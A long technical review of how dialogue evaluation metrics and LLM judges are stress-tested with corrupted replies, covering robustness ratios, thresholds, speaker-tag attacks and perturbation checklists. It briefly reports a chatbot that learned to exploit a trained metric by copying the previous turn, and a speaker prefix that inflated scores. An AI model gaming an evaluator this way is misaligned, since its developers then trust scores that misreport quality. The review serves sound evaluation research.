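The satisfaction predictor in Khalid and Lee's study did well on paraphrases only because it gave nearly every reply the same score. In Wu and colleagues' formula, a constant score makes the second term zero, and only the first term, which ties the model to human scores, keeps training from producing a model that does this. Similarly, in *JudgeSense*, an evaluator that is wrong about every item still gets a perfect stability score of 1.0 if it is wrong in the same way under both phrasings, because the benchmark treats correctness separately.

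A less obvious case is a metric that scores only the facts in a reply, not the wording. It would handle paraphrases very well and could still detect that Marcus is not the driver. But it would also give top scores to "allow me purchase you luncheon" and to a curt version of a kind remark. Adding wrong names and contradictions to the test would not reveal this flaw, since those change the facts. The test also needs replies in which only the wording is worse, such as those with repeated phrases, broken grammar or an unsuitable tone, and the metric should score these below a good paraphrase of the same reply.

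## Language models as evaluators: fourteen kinds of damage to replies and dialogues

Khalid and Lee corrupted only the last turn of a conversation and tested metrics built from small networks. Zhang and colleagues used seven of the same corruptions on LLM evaluators and added seven that damage a whole dialogue. The evaluators were ChatGPT, Google's PaLM-2 and five open models, including Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat. GPT-4 was already available in 2023 but was not in this test, so the results are dated and didn't cover the strongest model even then. Their measure is still worth examining because anyone who tests an evaluator by how far its scores fall will face the same difficulties.

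### Damaging a whole dialogue

The table gives invented examples of the seven dialogue-level corruptions, applied to Lena and Ben's conversation about viewing a flat. The last column gives the threshold, which is how far the score had to fall for Zhang and colleagues to count the damage as detected.

| Corruption | Example | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | Ben accepts Lena's offer to come before she has made it. | 0.2 |
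| Replaced utterance | Ben's remark about the car becomes "The bank shuts at four." | 0.1 |
| Duplicated utterance | Ben says twice, in the same words, that Priya is driving. | 0.1 |
| Generic utterance | When Lena offers to come, Ben says "I don't know." | 0.2 |
| Self-contradiction | Ben says that Priya is driving him, and later that he is going alone by train. | 0.1 |
| Repeating the other speaker | Lena asks whether Ben would like her to come, and he repeats her question. | 0.1 |
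| Reduced content | Ben's answers shrink to "Yes" and "Yes please." | 0.2 |

Corrupting a turn in the middle of a dialogue can make later turns incoherent. If the tester changes Ben's remark about the car to one about a bank, Ben's later mention of Priya's spare seat has no context. This can't happen when the tester changes only the last turn. But one bad turn is a small part of a long conversation, so a fair score for the whole might drop only a little. This is probably why Zhang and colleagues set the threshold as low as 0.1 for four of the corruptions.

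Some of the changes may do no harm. Two people can greet each other in either order, and "Yes please" is a good answer to Lena's offer. Reducing the content makes the conversation less interesting but no less coherent.

Most of the dialogues came from a collection of rated conversations published with the FED metric. Zhang and colleagues took 40 of them and made five damaged versions of each. For self-contradiction they used DECODE, a collection in which people deliberately wrote turns that contradict something the same speaker said earlier. This avoids the main weakness of Khalid and Lee's negation rule, which is that it can turn one acceptable answer into another.

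Five versions of the same dialogue are not independent tests. For a result near 40%, the margin of error is about 7 points if all 200 pairs are treated as independent, but about 15 if a model tends to succeed or fail on all versions of a dialogue. Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

### Scoring by the probability of "Yes"

The open models never wrote a rating. Zhang and colleagues gave each one the conversation and a yes-or-no question about its quality, then read off how probable the model considered each answer. The score is the share of "Yes" among the two:

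*score* = *P*(Yes) / [*P*(Yes) + *P*(No)]

If a model assigns a probability of 54% to "Yes", 18% to "No" and the rest to other words, the score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.18), or 0.75. The method needs only one pass through the model, gives the same result every time and rarely produces ties. It also works with models that produce long text instead of a number, as some of the open models in the DSTC11 competition did.

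But the score measures how likely the model is to answer "Yes", not exactly how good the reply is. A model can be almost certain that two replies are both acceptable even though one is much better. Both then score near 1, and the difference between them is hard to detect with a fixed threshold. Suppose damage lowers a score from 0.97 to 0.90. The odds of "Yes" fall by more than two-thirds, from about 32:1 to 9:1, but the score falls by only 0.07, which is below even the lowest threshold. A fall from 0.55 to 0.40 would pass a threshold of 0.1, though the odds fall by less than half. Comparing the odds, or their logarithms, would treat the two cases more evenly.

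ChatGPT and PaLM-2 instead rated each item from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratings over five runs. They probably had to use this method because commercial services at that time often didn't show users the probabilities behind an answer.

### The robustness ratio

For a corruption with threshold *t* and *N* pairs of texts, the measure is:

*robustness ratio* = (1/*N*) × number of pairs with *s* − *s*′ > *t*

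Here *s* is the score of the original and *s*′ the score of the damaged version. For example, an open model might give a dialogue a score of 0.75. After the order is shuffled, the model assigns a probability of 45% to "Yes" and 30% to "No", so the score is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. The evaluator has ranked the two versions correctly, but the pair counts as a failure because the score fell by 0.15 and the threshold for shuffled order is 0.2. The same fall would count as a success for a duplicated utterance, where the threshold is lower.

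A low ratio can therefore mean that the evaluator scored the damaged text higher, scored both texts the same, or scored the damaged text lower but by less than the threshold. Only the first is a wrong preference. Vasselli and colleagues' attack success rate separates the last case from the other two, because it counts any drop in score in the metric's favour.

In the single-reply tests, a model's score had to fall by 0.3 for a random reply and by 0.2 for the other six corruptions. PaLM-2 met the threshold for 62% of the random replies and ChatGPT for 39%. On contradictions, four of the models reached about 53%, but ChatGPT reached only 10%. The models did worst on repeated words, where none exceeded 14%. On whole dialogues, LLaMA-2-Chat did best, with an average ratio of 0.386 over the seven corruptions.

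These figures are harder to compare than they look. A random reply had to produce a larger fall than a repetitive one, so the gap between 62% and 14% would probably be even wider with equal thresholds. The negation rule can leave a reply as good as before, so the highest possible score on the contradiction test may have been well below 100%, and 53% could be a fairly good result.

### One threshold, two scales

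The thresholds are equally strict for probabilities and for ratings from 1 to 5 only if Zhang and colleagues first rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They mention no such step in the paper or its appendix.

The difference would be large. An average of five whole-number ratings moves in steps of 0.2, so each threshold can be expressed as total rating points lost over the five runs. The table gives the smallest total loss that exceeds each threshold.

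| Threshold | Points lost over five runs, ratings left as they are | Points lost over five runs, ratings rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 7 |

Without rescaling, ChatGPT would pass on a random reply if two of its five ratings dropped from 4 to 3. With rescaling, the ratings would have to drop by an average of 1.4 points. (At 0.2 without rescaling, even the computer's rounding matters. A loss of one point is a fall of exactly 0.2, and in ordinary computer arithmetic 4.0 − 3.8 comes out slightly above 0.2, but 3.8 − 3.6 slightly below.)

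If the ratings were not rescaled, the test was much easier for the two proprietary models. PaLM-2's lead on random replies could then come from its rating scale, and ChatGPT's 10% on contradictions would be a very poor result for such an easy test. If the ratings were rescaled, ChatGPT's had to fall by a full point on average for a contradiction to count as detected, so the 10% could leave out many falls of half a point.

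Another study makes the strict reading somewhat more likely. In *SLIDE*, GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind ChatGPT in 2023, rejected 91% of the written negatives in DailyDialog++. These should be harder to reject than random replies, so it would be odd if a closely related model hardly reacted to random ones. But GPT-3.5 was also harsh on good replies. If a good reply gets a 2, its rating can fall by only one point, or 0.25 after rescaling, which is too little for the random-reply test. Harshness towards the originals could therefore explain part of ChatGPT's 39%, even if it gave every random reply the lowest rating.

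Rescaling would not fully solve the problem, because two evaluators' scores can be spread differently over the same scale. One evaluator's scores might range from 0.1 to 0.9, while nearly all of another's lie between 0.6 and 0.8. The second could rank every pair correctly without its score ever dropping by 0.2.

### What a random scorer would get

The ratio also lacks a natural zero. An evaluator that ignored the text and picked each score evenly at random between 0 and 1 would pass with probability:

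*P*(*s* − *s*′ > *t*) = (1 − *t*)² / 2

That gives 40.5% at a threshold of 0.1, 32% at 0.2 and 24.5% at 0.3. The average over the seven dialogue-level corruptions, which use different thresholds, is 36.9%, just below the top score of 38.6% from LLaMA-2-Chat.

LLaMA-2-Chat was not necessarily guessing. A model's scores are usually much less scattered than random numbers, and a steady evaluator would seldom cross the threshold by accident. But a steady evaluator that catches two in five damaged dialogues could have the same ratio as an erratic one that catches none. Telling them apart requires knowing how often the score *rose* by more than the threshold, and that figure is missing. A random scorer produces large rises as often as large falls, so 39% falls would be evidence that a model detects damage if it had only 5% rises, but not if it had 37%.

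On single replies, PaLM-2's 62% for random replies is far above the 24.5% baseline (if its scale was comparable), and 53% for contradictions is well above the 32% baseline. The 14% for repetition is far below what random scores would produce, so the scores there must have been fairly steady, with the repeated words changing them little or not at all.

Pang-C, which runs on the much smaller GPT-2, caught nearly all the repetitive replies in Khalid and Lee's test. Its threshold may have been far lower, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a language model can easily detect repetition from word probabilities. A model that answers a question about the reply instead can still answer "Yes" for a clumsy sentence with sensible content.

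### One flaw in one turn: the models of 2026

A more recent test, *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), avoids the threshold by having the evaluator choose between two conversations. In both, a user asks an assistant about a research paper or a company's financial report, but one conversation has a single flaw in one turn. The evaluator gets credit only if it correctly picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the type of flaw.

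Of the seven types of flaw, self-contradiction is the closest to the older tests, but it is much subtler than an added "not". For example, the assistant might call something the primary factor in one turn and one of several factors in a later turn. The other types are evasive answers, badly organised answers, invented answers, unnecessary refusals, forgotten instructions and failure to ask what an ambiguous question means.

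A language model wrote the two conversations separately. If the flawed one were an edited copy of the good one, an evaluator could find the flaw by comparing them line by line. The good conversation also puts the assistant in the same difficult situation. For example, when the flaw is an invented answer, the user in the good conversation also asks about something the document doesn't cover, but the assistant admits that it can't tell.

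Tang and colleagues tested 21 models on 652 pairs and rated both the models and the pairs on one Elo scale, like that used for chess players. A model with rating *R* solves a pair with rating *D* with probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *R*)/400))

Missed clarifications were the hardest type, with a median rating of 1525, followed by badly organised answers at 1475. Invented answers and unnecessary refusals were the easiest, both at 849. The table shows how often, according to the formula, four of the models should solve a typical pair from two of these types.

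| Evaluator | Elo rating | Missed clarification | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 88% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

A good evaluator from 2026 can usually find one subtle flaw in one turn, but the choice of model matters a lot. Newer or more expensive models were not always better. Opus 4.7 ranked below Sonnet 4.6, and four rewritten prompts did not close the gap. The weakest models also tended to label every flaw as evasion, overusing that label by up to 41.6 percentage points. A test based only on choosing the better conversation would therefore have given them credit for some judgements they could not explain. Still, leaving out the type of flaw hardly changed the order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.97).

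A model has an advantage on a test it wrote. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the pairs and came second. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, GPT-5.5 dropped to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 models stayed in nearly the same order. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. An evaluator's result is therefore doubtful if the same model made the corruptions. This was not a concern with word swaps and shuffled turns.

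Even careful filtering leaves some faulty items. An automatic check had already rejected about a third of the 1,200 pairs, including 130 of the 174 meant to contain a badly organised answer, mostly because the answer was still clear enough. When Tang and colleagues then went through 120 of the surviving pairs themselves, they found 17 (14%) that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, close to the 16% of failures in Khalid and Lee's own check. The bad pairs were concentrated among those that most models got wrong, so Tang and colleagues removed the hardest 5% from the final test. This may also have removed some pairs that were sound but difficult, though it made almost no difference to the ranking.

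### Single scores from newer models

Tang and colleagues also had the 21 models score each conversation on its own, from 1 to 10, for a sample of 100 pairs. This method is much closer to what Zhang and colleagues did. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversation more than 4 points above the flawed one. For the three weakest models, the average gap was less than 1 point.

Any fixed threshold would treat these models very differently. An evaluator that took exactly one point off every flawed conversation would order every pair correctly, but its robustness ratio at a threshold of 1 would be zero. An average gap below 1 could also come from an evaluator that takes off five points but catches only one flaw in six. These evaluators would need different fixes, because the first only has a narrow scale while the second misses most flaws. The two methods ranked the models somewhat differently,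 with a rank correlation of 0.81, so an evaluator that compares conversations well does not always score a single conversation as well.

### Repetition and contradiction in ordinary chat

*RankJudge* covers assistants that answer questions about documents, where a careful reader can check most claims. For small talk, the evidence on newer models comes from natural faults rather than planted ones. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) had people mark the faults in 600 conversations between chatbots and simulated users in six languages, then asked models including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find them. They describe the best models as close to human level on repetition, which was the weakest point of the 2023 models. A lack of empathy or common sense was much harder to detect, and even the top models scored below 0.4 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real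 faults found with the share of reported faults that were real.

"Close to human level" is a modest standard for repetition, because people disagreed about it more than about most other faults. In a significance test from the same study, the human annotators still beat the best model on every type of fault except unintelligible text. GPT-4.1 picked out the conversations that seemed to contain faults, so the sample probably has too few of the faults that language models overlook.

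The results in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) are less encouraging. The rank correlation between human and LLM judgements ranged from 0.27 to 0.61 for repetition and from 0.04 to 0.29 for logical contradiction, depending on the judging model. A model can apparently find a contradiction in a discussion of a financial report and still differ from people on what counts as one in a conversation, where speakers change their minds, exaggerate and joke.

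Conversations among several people may be even harder for language models to judge. Samanta, Shohan and colleagues found in *Style over Substance* that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash agreed with human judgements only slightly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.11 to 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models could detect an extreme change of topic, much as PaLM-2 did best with random replies, but they preferred remarks in the style of an AI assistant to natural ones. The fourteen corruptions would not reveal this preference, because none makes a reply more polished. A tester could rewrite Ben's "Yes please, Priya has a spare seat" as "Certainly! I would greatly value your perspective, and transport is available", and check whether the score goes up.

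## Speaker tags, stock replies and repeated context: a 2025 ranking test

In 2023 a team from Cornell University entered the same replies twice in a competition for AI teachers. In one of the entries, every reply began with "teacher:". That entry came third, and the one without the prefix came sixth.

In the competition described in *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (Tack, Kochmar and colleagues, 2023), eight teams built programs to supply the teacher's next turn in 273 short passages from online English lessons. BERTScore compared each reply with the real teacher's, and DialogRPT scored it in its context. The Cornell replies came from GPT-4. The prefix raised the average score from DialogRPT's network for votes from 0.40 to 0.52, and DialogRPT's combined score from 0.36 to 0.47, the highest in the competition. It lowered the score from the network trained on random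 comments from 0.93 to 0.86, too little to cancel the gain. The real teachers' replies had a combined score of 0.32, below eight of the ten entries.

The organisers collected human ratings only for the top three entries, so the prefix got the GPT-4 replies into the final round. Raters who worked in education ranked all three finalists above the real teachers. Some raters found the teachers' typos and casual spelling unprofessional. The GPT-4 replies were evidently good, but the prefix had raised their DialogRPT scores for a reason unrelated to quality. Another team found that answering "Hello" every time would have earned the highest score from DialogRPT's vote-prediction network.

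BERTScore also had problems with these lessons. *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses* (Hicke, Masand and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the right answer is that a charger must be disconnected. BERTScore gave the wrong answer, "plugged in", a slightly higher score (0.91) than "disconnected" (0.90). Tack and colleagues called for metrics better suited to teaching. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (2025) describes a later competition in which the task was to assess tutors' replies, supplied by the organisers, to students who had made a mistake in mathematics.

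The winners in 2023, Vasselli, Vasselli and colleagues (2023), had GPT-3.5 write several candidate replies and used DialogRPT to choose one. Three members of that team later built a benchmark that tests metrics for this use by checking whether a metric ranks a corrupted reply above the original.

### Four groups of corrupted replies

Vasselli and colleagues' 2025 benchmark uses 100 conversations from DailyDialog and 60 from Topical-Chat. Its corruptions fall into four groups. The examples here apply them to Ben's reply to Lena, "Yes please, Priya has a spare seat and I'd like your opinion."

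| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Speaker tag | teacher: Yes please, Priya has a spare seat and I'd like your opinion. |
| Stock reply | I don't know, what do you think? |
| Ungrammatical reply | Priya seat opinion |
| Repeated context | Would you like me to come? Yes please, Priya has a spare seat and I'd like your opinion. |

The ungrammatical group reuses word edits from the ADEM test. For repeated context, the corrupted reply either copies the previous turn or, as in the example, copies it and then adds the original reply.

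A corruption succeeds when the corrupted reply scores at least as high as the original. The text of the 2025 paper defines the attack success rate as how often the original scores higher, but the figures in its table are the corruptions' success rates. Under the text's definition, GPT-4o's average of 0.03 with weighted ratings would mean that it preferred the original only 3% of the time. Vasselli and Watanabe, in the 2024 forerunner, give the definition that fits the figures. They count ties as successes because a program that uses the metric to choose between tied replies might pick the bad one. This is the worst case, since a program that broke ties at random would pick the bad reply only half the time.

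### UniEval and the GPT models in the 2024 version

*Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced UniEval, a metric built on the language model T5. UniEval answers a yes-or-no question about one quality of a text at a time, such as coherence. It computes its score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", like the open models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Those models relied on prompts alone, whereas UniEval was trained specifically for this task.

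In that training, the model first learns from 185,523 general examples, which include questions about whether one sentence follows from another and whether a sentence is acceptable English. It then trains on 30,000 examples for each quality, half good texts and half texts that a program has spoiled. To spoil the fluency of a summary, for instance, the program repeats, deletes or shuffles a run of words. Zhong and colleagues teach the qualities one after another and mix in some earlier examples each time, because training on all the qualities at once made the metric worse at judging several of them.

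UniEval's dialogue version learned from Topical-Chat and includes a question about how well the reply uses a given fact. DailyDialog has no such facts, so Vasselli and Watanabe dropped that question, reworded the one about content and combined three scores:

*score* = 0.4 × *content* + 0.2 × *grammar* + 0.4 × *relevance*

These changes raised UniEval's Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.29 to 0.49. Both figures come from the same 100 conversations, so the second may be somewhat inflated.

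They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate each reply from 1 to 5 for content, grammar, relevance and overall quality, and averaged the four ratings. The table gives the success rates in their test, averaged over the corruptions in each group, where a low rate is good for the metric.

| Group | Corruptions | DialogRPT | UniEval | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker tags | 3 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
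| Stock replies | 8 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Ungrammatical replies | 7 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Repeated context | 2 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

DialogRPT ranked the tagged reply higher almost every time, whether the tag was "teacher:", "agent:" or "user:". It was therefore probably responding to a word and a colon at the start of the reply, and the competition result had little to do with teachers. More strangely, replies with jumbled word order succeeded with DialogRPT in 80% of cases and those with reversed word order in 15%, although both are nonsense.

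UniEval did best on ungrammatical replies. If its training data for dialogue was corrupted in the same ways as its training data for summaries, it was trained on examples similar to those in the test, as MAUDE had been. The result would then be weaker evidence of how UniEval would handle a new kind of bad grammar.

### Why UniEval accepts a copied turn

UniEval scored a copy of the previous turn at least as high as the original reply in 67% of comparisons. When the reply was the copy followed by the original, the rate was 85%. Vasselli and Watanabe attribute this to the usual practice of training metrics with random replies as negative examples. The chatbot in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* had learned to exploit the same weakness in USR.

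UniEval's formula also favors a copy in other ways. A turn written by a person is normally in good English, so copying it should not lower the grammar score. If copying also raises the relevance score, only the content score, which is 40% of the total, can lower the result.

In Topical-Chat, however, the average success rate for repeated context in the 2025 test was only 0.04, compared with 0.76 in DailyDialog. Vasselli and colleagues point to the length of the replies, which average 7.8 tokens (words or parts of words) in DailyDialog and 22.9 in Topical-Chat. A longer original reply has more content, so a copy of the previous turn may be less likely to rank above it.

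This explanation has several problems. None of the eight stock replies succeeded more than 14% of the time against UniEval in DailyDialog, though they should have done better if short originals were easy to beat. Length also doesn't explain the results for the version that puts the copy in front of the original. Turns in the same conversation tend to have similar lengths, so the copy would make up roughly half of the corrupted reply in either dataset. And against GPT-4, with the same short DailyDialog replies, the copy alone succeeded only 1% of the time and the copy followed by the original 8%.

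UniEval's training seems a more likely cause. Its training examples of good replies came from Topical-Chat, so the originals there resemble them and may score close to the maximum, leaving little room for a corrupted reply to score as high or higher. In DailyDialog, it scored unfamiliar conversations using a question it had not been trained on. But the two datasets differ in length, familiarity and question wording, so the results can't separate these causes. Sorting the DailyDialog replies by length would be a simple check. If the rate stayed near 0.76 for originals of 20 tokens or more, length would not be the reason.

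### Direct and weighted ratings

For the 2025 benchmark, Vasselli and colleagues tested LLM evaluators with both direct ratings and ratings weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.3, the weighted rating is:

0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2

The direct rating would normally be 4. If a speaker tag changes the probabilities to 0.15, 0.6 and 0.25, the direct rating is still 4, so the two replies tie and the corruption succeeds. The weighted rating falls to 4.1, so the original reply ranks higher.

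The table shows how much this mattered for GPT-4o on DailyDialog.

| | Direct rating | Weighted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.562 | 0.526 |
| Average attack success rate | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Success rate of speaker tags | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The direct rating correlates slightly better with human judgments, but it is more than three times as likely to fail the corruption test, largely because of ties on speaker tags. If the average weights the four groups equally, speaker tags account for 0.06 of the 0.07 gap between the two methods.

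The success rate of 0.03 for weighted ratings means that GPT-4o gave the tagged reply a lower weighted rating nearly every time. If the tags had made no difference, the weighted ratings would have moved slightly up about as often as down, and the rate would have been near 0.5. The tags did affect GPT-4o's weighted ratings, but often too little to change the number it wrote.

GPT-4o's direct ratings also differed a lot from tag to tag. "teacher:" succeeded in 1% of cases, "user:" in 39% and "agent:" in 42%. Chatbot transcripts often use labels like "user" and "agent", so GPT-4o may have read these tags as formatting, while "teacher:" suggests that a new speaker has joined. GPT-4 had shown the same pattern in the 2024 test (0.17 for "teacher:" and 0.67 for each of the others), where it was told that the speakers were Alice and Bob and to pay close attention to who was speaking.

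A finer scale may not be an easier way to avoid ties, because models don't use one evenly. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate summaries from 1 to 100. Across 64,000 ratings, the models used only some of the numbers and strongly favoured a few, such as 90 and 95. Newer models also favour certain numbers. When *Same Judgement, Different Scores* asked GPT-5-mini for ratings between 6.2 and 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. Two unrelated texts with ratings from that distribution would tie at 7.0 about a third of the time, and an original reply and a lightly edited copy would probably tie more often.

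Weighting can also help outside dialogue. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which scored companies' climate disclosures, weighted ratings separated the companies on an "A-List" from the rest more clearly than single ratings did. But weighting requires access to the model's probabilities. Vasselli and Watanabe used direct ratings in 2024 because they expected OpenAI to withdraw that access. Testers without it can average several ratings of the same reply, as Zhang and colleagues did, but this costs more.

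### Whether a speaker tag makes a reply worse

Counting a tie as a failure makes sense only if the corrupted reply is worse than the original. The stock reply "Cucumber" is clearly worse, but this is doubtful for some of the other corruptions.

People in the ADEM study still rated replies without punctuation as excellent, so a sound metric that gives ratings from 1 to 5 should often give a reply the same rating with and without punctuation. The benchmark would count each tie as a success for the corruption. GPT-4o's direct ratings had a success rate of 0.19 for missing punctuation, and some of those ratings may have been correct. Punctuation does matter in a few replies, such as "We leave at six?", which becomes a statement without its question mark.

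Whether a speaker tag is an error depends on where the reply appears. "user:" before a user's turn is ordinary formatting in a transcript, but "agent: Yes please" looks like a small technical fault in a chat window. "teacher:" is wrong in front of Ben's reply because Ben isn't a teacher, but it was accurate in the 2023 competition, where the programs wrote the teacher's turns. Across all these cases, a tester can reasonably require only that the tag not raise the score. Under that rule a tie is a pass, and many of GPT-4o's failures would disappear. DialogRPT would still fail, because its scores have enough decimal places to make ties rare and the prefix raised its average in the competition by 0.11.

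The choice of rule also affects the benchmark's main conclusion, that a metric that correlates better with human judgments isn't always more robust. The table shows this effect in the 2024 figures. Its third column averages all 20 corruptions, and its last column leaves out the three speaker tags and missing punctuation.

| Metric | Human correlation | All 20 corruptions | Without the doubtful four |
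|---|---|---|---|
| DialogRPT | −0.02 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| UniEval | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Over all 20 corruptions, UniEval matches GPT-4's average success rate despite a much lower correlation with human ratings. Without the four corruptions that may not make a reply worse, GPT-4 is far ahead, and the metrics rank in nearly the same order by success rate as by correlation. Only UniEval and GPT-3.5 swap places, and their success rates are close. Much of the disagreement between the two measures therefore comes from those four corruptions.

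The averages also depend on how many corruptions each group contains. UniEval's one serious weakness, repeated context, accounts for two of the 20 corruptions. If the four groups had equal weight, UniEval's average would be 0.23 and GPT-4's 0.16. For a developer choosing replies with UniEval, the 0.76 for repeated context matters more than either average, especially if the chatbot tends to echo the user.

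The split is still real in one respect, since a developer could not tell from UniEval's correlation of 0.49 that the metric scores a copy of the previous turn above a good answer. GPT-3.5 has a higher correlation and nearly the same fault.

### Dull replies and newer evaluators

Most of the stock replies are irrelevant as well as dull, which makes them easy to reject. Examples are "Hello" in the middle of a conversation and "fantastic! how are you?", which ADEM had overrated. In the 2024 test, the latter succeeded in 23% of cases against DialogRPT, 13% against UniEval and 3% against each GPT model. The most successful stock replies could plausibly follow many turns. "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" succeeded in 49% of cases against DialogRPT and 19% against GPT-3.5, and "I don't know, what do you think?" in 43% and 18%.

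These results are therefore weak evidence about whether an evaluator detects dullness. A harder test would use a reply that fits but adds nothing. When Lena offers to come to the viewing, for example, Ben could say "Sure, that sounds good." This answers her but leaves out the spare seat and the reason he wants her there. An evaluator meant to measure interest should score the original reply higher.

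No one seems to have rerun the benchmark on the leading models of 2026. A rerun would probably reveal little about stock replies, because none of the eight succeeded more than 3% of the time even against GPT-4 in 2024. Copied turns would be more informative if the tester made them less obvious. GPT-4 could reject an exact copy, but a chatbot may also restate the user's question in new words and add nothing, and the benchmark includes no such corruption.

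## Whether artificial errors match human ratings and real chatbot errors

Most of the tests so far have required only that a metric score the original reply above the corrupted one. A metric can pass and still be a poor substitute for human raters, because it might penalize a missing comma as much as a contradiction, or catch only errors that chatbots rarely make.

### How far the score should fall

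Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, compared how much a metric's score fell with the penalty people would give. They wrote 34 templates for altering six kinds of generated text, including translations, image captions and dialogue replies. Most templates are meant to worsen one quality without affecting the others. The table shows some of the templates they applied to replies from DailyDialog++, with examples from the paper.

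| Quality | Original | Changed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Making sense | I enjoy having your daughter in my class. | I don't enjoy having your daughter in my class. |
| Avoiding repetition | I like ice creams | I like ice creams, ice creams |
| Listening | I need to book a taxi | I'm sorry, can you repeat? |
| Relevance | I am new to coding. | I am scared of snakes. |
| Fluency | We play badminton every evening. | We badminton every evening play. |
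| None (harmless change) | The mangoes are delicious. | The mangoes are tasty. |

Their measure is:

*deviation* = (*h*′ − *h*) − (*f*′ − *f*)

Here *h* and *f* are the human score and the metric's score for the original, *h*′ and *f*′ are the scores for the changed version, and all four run from 0 to 1. The deviation is zero when the metric's score moved exactly as far as the human score, negative when the metric was too lenient, and positive when it was too harsh.

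Suppose people lower their rating of Ben's reply by 0.05 when it is missing a comma and by 0.70 when it contains "Priya has no spare seat", while a metric lowers its score by 0.30 in both cases. The metric correctly ranks the original reply above each corrupted version, but its deductions deviate from the human ones by +0.25 and −0.40. A developer who relied on it would have no reason to prefer a chatbot that omits commas to one that contradicts itself.

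A rough calculation from the real ratings in the ADEM study gives a deviation of about −0.3 for replies cut down to their nouns, pronouns and verbs. People marked these replies down heavily, but ADEM did not.

For dialogue, the main finding of Sai and colleagues was that no metric, including DEB and MAUDE, was sensitive to generic replies such as "ok", "thanks" or "I'm sorry, can you repeat?", which people penalized heavily. In a separate check against existing human ratings of chatbots, neither DEB nor MAUDE correlated well with the ratings of individual qualities. Human ratings of interest and enjoyment were correlated (0.76), but those for avoiding repetition and making sense correlated only weakly with most of the other qualities, so a single score could hardly match them all.

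The human ratings are weaker evidence than the formula implies. Fifteen computer science graduates gave each template one penalty from 0 to 10, and nobody rated the individual replies. Suppose a negation ruins half the replies and leaves the rest as good as before. A perfect metric would lower its score only for the ruined half, so its average drop would be too small to match a penalty that the annotators had set with a ruined reply in mind.

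The annotators also judged how much a change altered the meaning or essence of a sentence, not how much worse it made the reply. "No thanks, I'd rather go alone" reverses Ben's answer to Lena, but it may be just as good a reply. The heavy penalty for generic replies reflected the annotators' dislike of chatbots that give them *frequently*. A metric that scores one reply at a time can't account for how often the chatbot has said "thanks", and sometimes "thanks" is the right answer. It is therefore less clear that the metrics fail on generic replies.

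### Whether artificial damage ranks metrics as people do

A developer choosing a metric may care less about how far each score falls than about which metric is best. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) tested whether artificial damage can identify the best metric. They had language models damage good texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention, and measured how closely each metric's scores followed the damage. They also measured how closely the metrics' scores followed human ratings of real outputs, then correlated the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the artificial damage ranked the metrics exactly as the human ratings did.

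The values were between 0.77 and 0.96 for answers to factual questions in Czech and Slovak, but only 0.28 to 0.49 for English-to-Czech translation. For news summaries they ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending largely on which model corrupted the text. Czech-to-Ukrainian translation reached 0.79 to 0.95, partly because the default version of ROUGE discards Cyrillic letters, so it failed on both kinds of text and made the ranking easier.

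Eigler and colleagues did not test dialogue. Factual answers may do well because they mostly fail by getting the fact wrong. A dialogue reply can fail in many more ways, so dialogue is probably closer to summaries. The same calculation on Vasselli and Watanabe's four metrics gives 0.63 over all 20 corruptions and 0.80 without the four corruptions that may not make a reply worse, but four metrics are far too few to draw a conclusion from.

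### The faults in GPT-3.5's conversations

Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *Soda-Eval*, looked at naturally occurring errors in SODA, a collection of 1.5 million conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote from short everyday scenarios. They read 100 of these conversations and compared the faults with those found in an earlier study of four chatbots from before 2022.

| Fault | Older chatbots | GPT-3.5 |
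|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 71% |
| Irrelevant | 48% | 0% |
| Lacks common sense | 28% | 12% |
| Incoherent (mainly contradictions) | 15% | 14% |
| Repetitive | 7% | 8% |
| Not fluent | 1% | 0% |

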